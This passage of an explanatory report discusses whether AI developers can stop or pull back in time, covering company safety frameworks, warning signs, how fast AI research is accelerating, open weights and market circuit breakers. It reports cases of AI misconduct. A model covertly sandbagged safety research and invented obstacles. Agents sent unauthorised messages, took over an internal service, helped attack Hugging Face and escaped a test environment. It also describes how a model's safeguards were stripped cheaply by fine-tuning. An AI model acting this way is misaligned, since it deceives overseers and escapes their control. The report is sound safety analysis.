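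OpenAI and Google DeepMind use both methods. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. "Critical" ability requires them during development too, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards must achieve.

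The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds and places alert levels below them, so that an alarm should come before the next round of tests is due. Before releasing a model that reaches a threshold, the company must write a *safety case*, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both left themselves room to do less if their rivals did less. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

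Every plan needs all five steps of pulling back to succeed, but each puts most of the weight on different ones.

| Plan | Trigger | Promised response | Steps under most strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches High or Critical ability | Safeguards before release, or already during development | Recognising the sign; making the action work |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model reaches an alert level | A safety case that a company body must approve | Recognising the sign; deciding to act |
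| Anthropic's current policy | A model reaches a capability threshold | Published risk reports and safety goals, with delays in some competitive situations | Recognising the sign; deciding to act |
| Gradual release | Users or monitors find a fault | Correction or rollback | Getting a sign while the harm is small; acting in time |

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI. The 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was about to reach the next level of ability and the company did not have the matching safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or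 deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

Part of Anthropic's plan worked. To meet its own standard, the company built programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the third level of safeguards in May 2025. When tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic treated it as though it had.

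Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found preset thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

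This is one of the few cases where a developer's expectation about stopping can be compared with what later happened. Anthropic had expected tests to give clearer answers than they did. The problem arose at the second step, recognising the sign, and the laboratory trial also shows why the fifth step was in doubt. If a study takes eight months and a stronger model appears every four months, the results always describe a model that the company has already replaced.

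Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but found that they moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness. Amodei made the same complaint in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Some of the safeguards that the old policy implied were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

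Anthropic's remaining reason for continuing is that if one careful company stops while others go on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Whether this justifies continuing depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and two careless ones have a 5 percent chance each. The total risk is about 10.7 percent. If the careful company stops, the risk falls to about 9.8 percent. But if losing its safety research raises the other two companies' risk from 5 to 5.5 percent each, the total returns to about 10.7 percent. If their risk rises by less than that, stopping still lowers the total.

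Critics regard the change as a broken promise. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a published report admitting to high risk is unlikely to be as credible. They also say other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *responsible scaling policy v3* that it was still easy to get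 the impression that Anthropic was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

Defenders of the change reply that a promise nobody will keep is worse than no promise. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, since declaring that a threshold had been crossed could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. The Californian bank managers who were slow to write off their own bad loans had a similar incentive. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came round to it, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

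Both sides have a point. The defenders are probably right that the new policy describes Anthropic's likely behaviour more accurately, which makes it more honest, but it doesn't make a stop any more likely. Anyone who counted on the old promise when judging how safe it was to let development continue overestimated *s*, the chance of stopping in time.

### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against weapons misuse, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and work towards a public list of safety goals. It calls these goals ambitious but not "hard commitments", and it grades itself on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met one goal, building a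 system for attacking its own filters, almost three months ahead of schedule.

The policy still obliges Anthropic to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a *highly capable* model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

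Neither covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, when the temptation to race is greatest. For other cases, Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. This happens if models replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also happens if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

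Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold and changed it four times between March 2025 and July 2026. Under the latest revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed research up while other factors slow it down by as much, so that overall progress looks normal. Anthropic reasons that progress might then simply continue at the same rate. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold. Each revision may have been an improvement, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is refining its limit or just moving it, as the brokerage's traders moved theirs.

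In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. AP (2026) reported the same day that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

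Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe such matters to investors. An early version of its prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November Anthropic filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called this assessment uncertain.

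Deciding based on expected progress is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it is the right approach to a danger that grows quickly. But if the crossing happened earlier, as METR suspects, recognising the sign took nearly four months. METR said only that an earlier crossing was plausible, so the delay might have been shorter or there might have been none.

Crossing the threshold probably did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Amodei wrote later that month that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to argue that no competitor is close. The policy's other route to a delay requires strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, and there is little sign of that. Anthropic did decide to delay its next model, but this depended on its leaders' judgment in November rather than on a promise from 2023.

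### Will there be an unmistakable warning?

Companies that have not promised to stop may still stop after a frightening enough event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against relying on this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Drawing on Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment, he wrote that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since people have often noticed the smoke already. He expected no event to make it similarly acceptable to act on the danger of AI before it was too late.

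One of his reasons was that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. If leading researchers can't tell, everyone else may never feel entitled to worry. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that later signs of danger have mostly met with indifference.

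Others expect clear warnings because AI abilities develop unevenly. A model may be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at covering its tracks or keeping up a plan for weeks. Its early attempts at serious misconduct should therefore be clumsy and easy to see. The attack on Hugging Face fits this expectation well because the agents left records of tens of thousands of messages.

The reaction in 2026 also counts against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim. By September the heads of several AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, and nobody had to fear looking foolish for being alarmed. But a fire alarm is also meant to make people leave the building, and the AI companies have mostly paused for a few weeks and carried on. Yudkowsky may still be right to doubt that alarm would be enough, even if he was wrong about whether it would become acceptable.

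Clear warnings also depend on models not hiding what they do. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when described as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The monitors OpenAI relies on mostly missed the behaviour.

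The poor work seemed linked to ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. People did eventually notice, which gives some support to those who expect early failures to be visible. But the case still counts against both developers' plans. OpenAI expects safety research to help it judge whether to slow down, so hidden faults in that research could weaken its judgment. A model that held back in the same way during a capability test would look weaker than it was and might not trigger the threshold. Anthropic concedes in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

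The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed tracking indicators of danger from AI the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack, to depend less on a single dramatic event. Analysts list in advance what they would expect to see if the danger were growing, check each item regularly, and look for several changing together. For AI, the list might include agents exchanging messages without permission, unexplained use of passwords, and models that perform differently when they seem to know they are being tested.

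Such a list would have helped OpenAI in the early summer of 2026, when one team had seen the unauthorised messages and another was handling the security alert. It would have made a specific person responsible for connecting the two. But intelligence agencies' experience suggests keeping expectations modest. The KGB worked slowly on RYaN, and the Americans misread the quiet Soviet airfields in 1983. A list makes people look at the right things, but they still have to interpret what they see, and a long list produces false alarms of its own.

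### Does anyone stop while rivals continue?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave selected organisations access instead, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers used them. Anthropic did stop at the point of release, and it lost sales by doing so.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the first Mythos model did not stop anyone else. Three months later, OpenAI's models were capable enough to break into Hugging Face, and by November Anthropic had released a later model, Mythos 5.2. The decision is therefore best understood as a delay. A delay can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software, but it does not show that a company can hold back a dangerous ability permanently.

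In June Anthropic went further and called for the world to have the option of pausing frontier development, because it was concerned that AI systems would start to build their own successors. According to Fudan University analysts' summary of the argument, AI could then improve faster than governments could respond, until it was too late to intervene. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found little enthusiasm for the idea. One critic, Giansiracusa, called a pause "literally impossible" and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. The magazine noted that Anthropic made the appeal days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and that the company did not answer questions about how a pause would work.

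The next appeal came from employees. In July, more than 1,100 AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the United States government to help control the speed of development, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Pacing is different from pausing. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off. Pacing is easier to agree to, but another commenter quoted there admitted to having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

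Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Whatever a court decides, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations needed for a joint halt. This slows the companies' response, since they may have to wait for a government to act before they can agree on anything.

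Some companies have still stopped on their own. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September its agents escaped from a test environment again, and it paused training a second time. The improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

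These decisions show that a company can stop training and withhold a product under competitive pressure. They are less encouraging about the fourth step, because the first pause ended before OpenAI had fixed the problem that led to the second pause.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had already paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The pause on releases was a separate decision, though some reports described the training postponement as a delayed release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks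 a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of the teams that build the models.

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was not forced by an incident, which is encouraging because the company acted before harm occurred. Stopping before training starts is also easier than stopping afterwards, since there is no new model to lock away and no team waiting to use it. The delay may have cost less than companies fear. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, though one morning's trading can't show what a long pause would cost.

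Rivals have used some of the same language. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Constantin notes that a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends staying in the lead as a "Race to the Top". He writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies soon take an interest in that practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this harm is too great, because Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence and offers in return a safety standard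 he considers woefully inadequate.

Proposed waiting periods vary widely. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants about 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models if the rule applies to everyone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests perhaps nine months, about twenty times Anthropic's trial period. A wait helps only if it is longer than the time people need to find out what is wrong with a model. OpenAI took about six weeks from the first sighting of unauthorised messages to discover that its agents had taken over an internal service, so 14 days would not have been enough.

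Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He named no threshold or test alongside that promise, so outsiders cannot know what evidence would lead the company to stop.

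## Could AI improve faster than people can respond?

Whether a company should wait 14 days or nine months before building on a new model depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The faster it improves, the less time people have to respond.

### How fast AI models are improving

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software and cybersecurity, fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,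 and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024 and 12-hour tasks two years later.

METR's time horizon measure is becoming less reliable as models improve, because METR is running out of tasks that they fail. In May 2026 it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's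 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. Models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

Progress has been especially fast in mathematics, where answers are easier to check. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

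Models do much worse at everyday work inside AI companies than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared test-based estimates from METR of how long a task models can complete with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from staff giving agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But real work is also messier than a test, and it often isn't clear what counts as success.

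Which measure matters more depends on the danger. An agent trying to break into a computer can tell whether it has succeeded, so hacking resembles METR's tests. Running a company for a year is more like the messy work in Naam's comparison, and AI may take much longer to learn to do it well.

### Have forecasters been too slow or too fast?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the best model scored 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' models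 reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

Progress in time horizons was also underestimated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, which would grow to 24 hours by July if the recent trend continued.

Some forecasts, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. Steinhardt's forecasters expected image recognition to become harder to fool than it did. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over AI research and rapidly surpassing people. *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the scenario projected models would complete four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, managed only 25-minute tasks at that rate. But in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported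 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario's schedule, which they called "very unexpected". They now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

AI has often changed society more slowly than people predicted. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places.

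The errors therefore ran in both directions, and forecasters often gave ranges that were too narrow, which Moore and Healy call overprecision. Someone planning to stop in time should allow for faster progress than they expect, because underestimating progress can leave them no time to stop, while overestimating it usually only makes them more cautious than necessary.

### AI that does AI research

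The main argument for a sudden acceleration is that AI can do more and more of the research that produces better AI, so each improved model helps build the next one sooner. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that that increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to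 eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Models also do some open-ended research. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between the weaker model's results and the stronger model's best results each method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

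OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable figures for ordinary research work. In March, the company's agents completed 23 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help; in October, they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks had changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the company examined, but said AI had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

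None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving. METR tried to estimate this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

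If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster than before, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers must do four to nine times as much.
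3. Each discovery uses up some of the easier ideas, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. It roughly matches informal estimates by Anthropic's staff, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't mean people now judge their own speed any better.

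### When would progress keep speeding up?

A faster pace of AI research does not have to lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating. Economists and AI forecasters use a simple model to separate the two cases. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *R* the total research done so far:

*A* = *R*^*r*

The parameter *r* is the number of times that software quality doubles when total research doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. Each doubling of *A* then doubles the speed of research. But the next doubling of *A* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one did, so it takes

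2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long.

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so if the first took 4 months, the next two would take about 2.8 and 2 months. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so the next two would take 8 and 16 months.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling would take about 11 percent less time than the last, but the range includes values below 1, at which progress would slow. Even if *r* starts above 1, it should fall as software approaches the limits of what computers can do, so an explosion would eventually end, though it could first compress years of progress into months.

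### Why progress might stay slower

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and AI companies have a limited number. Training a large model also takes time, no matter how quickly AI writes the code. If half of research time goes to steps that AI can't speed up, making the other half instantaneous would only double the pace.

But more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. A reader of METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis calculated that if engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and that work was a strict bottleneck, useful code could not have more than doubled. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that the bottleneck was not strict, or that much of the code adds little.

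Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strongest version of this objection is wrong because Anthropic doubled its pace without a matching acceleration in computing power. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, and says an explosion "could go either way". But even without an explosion, he expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that people could handle that. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

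In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton, instead expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to find problems and adapt. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building them into products and getting people to use those products. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because laws and the risk of serious mistakes hold back use in areas such as medicine. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it.

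The record of radiology supports them, and slow adoption probably protects well against dangers that grow as society comes to depend on AI. It protects much less against an accident inside an AI company, because developers adopt their own models almost immediately. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How much time would be left?

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every *d* days, and the point of no return comes when it is *F* times as strong as when people could first have recognised it. Then

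available time = *d* × log₂ *F*,

which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Nobody knows *F* for any real danger. METR's time horizon also measures the difficulty of tasks, not danger, so the results are only a guide to scale.

| Doubling time | Available time if *F* is 4 | Available time if *F* is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 13 months | 26 months |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 9 months | 17 months |
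| 65 days (if the recent pace doubled) | 4 months | 9 months |

People can finish some responses within these times. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. Its study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to Lorica. If the doubling time were 65 days and *F* were 4, a similar study would leave less than two months to agree on what the results meant, decide what to do and act.

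Laws usually take longer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was introduced in January 2025 and came into force almost a year later, and the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, with most of its duties starting after that. A danger that doubled every 196 days and had a 16-fold margin when the EU's Act was proposed would have passed the point of no return more than a year before the Act entered into force.

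Governments can act much faster when they agree there is an emergency. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within a week of its introduction. By then hospitals were filling with patients, so few people needed convincing. With AI, people may spend most of the available time arguing about whether a danger exists.

Anthropic's reporting illustrates how hard it can be to agree on whether a warning sign has appeared. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a private report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The difference from two was far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but Anthropic's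 policy on automated research could apply once the pace reached twice the earlier rate.

### When a developer releases the weights

A developer can reach the point of no return sooner, and in a single step, by publishing a model's weights. Anyone who downloads these files can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can delete its own copy and withdraw the licence, but it can't find or erase all the other copies. It also can't see how people use the model, or make them install a safer version.

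In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them.

Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model by training it a little further. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The model kept its general abilities but no longer refused most harmful requests.

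Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it closely and means its users don't depend on one company. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so cloud companies could refuse service to some of the people who misuse them. For models with modest abilities, the benefits may well outweigh a risk that nobody can reverse. But a developer that publishes weights can't rely on gradual release as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It has to find any serious danger beforehand, or release the model through its own servers first and publish the weights only after watching how people use it.

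Published weights can also cut short the time that defenders gain when another developer withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

### Losing influence without an alarm

People could also have plenty of time and still fail to pull back. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future through many small, individually sensible decisions, even if no AI system rebelled or deceived anyone.

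Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, an organisation that keeps people in charge may lose out to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is the case for some governments that rely on oil revenue.

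Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. Companies could use their growing wealth from AI to influence politics, and governments that depended on those companies would find it harder to regulate them. People might still vote, but they would have less power to make a government respect the result. By the time most people wanted to reverse the change, they could have lost the economic and political influence to do so.

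Critics can reply that citizens would notice such a large loss of influence and still have years to vote for different rules. People could also use their own AI systems to follow politics and defend their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would give people more time. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and have not measured a loss of influence already under way, so nobody can say how likely it is or when it would become irreversible.

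Their argument is still a problem for anyone who relies on a clear warning. A fall in workers' share of income might be a sign, but it could also have an ordinary economic cause. At Anthropic, where staff have handed over much more of their work to AI than people at most organisations have, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company does not treat this as an emergency, and on its own it isn't one.

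## Which measures make pulling back more reliable?

People can improve their chances of pulling back by gaining more time to do it or by reducing the time they need. Stock exchanges, software companies and governments have tried both, and some of their methods have track records that can be checked. All of the methods have drawbacks, and at least one increased the danger.

### Stops that nobody has to order

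An automatic stop makes the third step, deciding to act, more reliable because it doesn't depend on people who might hesitate. It also shortens response time. The best-documented example is the stock market *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading when prices fall by a set amount.

American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6 percent in a day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if a broader index, the S&P 500, falls 7 percent, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

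In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the market hit the 7 percent limit four times in eight trading days, including one second after opening on 16 March. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities each time, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Prices fell further after each halt but never reached the 13 percent limit. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

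The exchanges wrote that report about their own system, and other researchers are less sure. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, although the halts helped stabilise the market overall. Hui Chen, a finance professor, told MIT Sloan that he saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts, and that it probably would have been fine without them. The episode is therefore good evidence that an automatic stop can act quickly and let people restart afterwards, but weaker evidence that the stop was needed.

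China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week. Under the rule, which took effect on 1 January 2016, a 5 percent move in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market hit the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33 p.m. On 7 January, it hit the first at 9:42 a.m., reopened 15 minutes later and closed for the day at 9:58, after about 13 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day.

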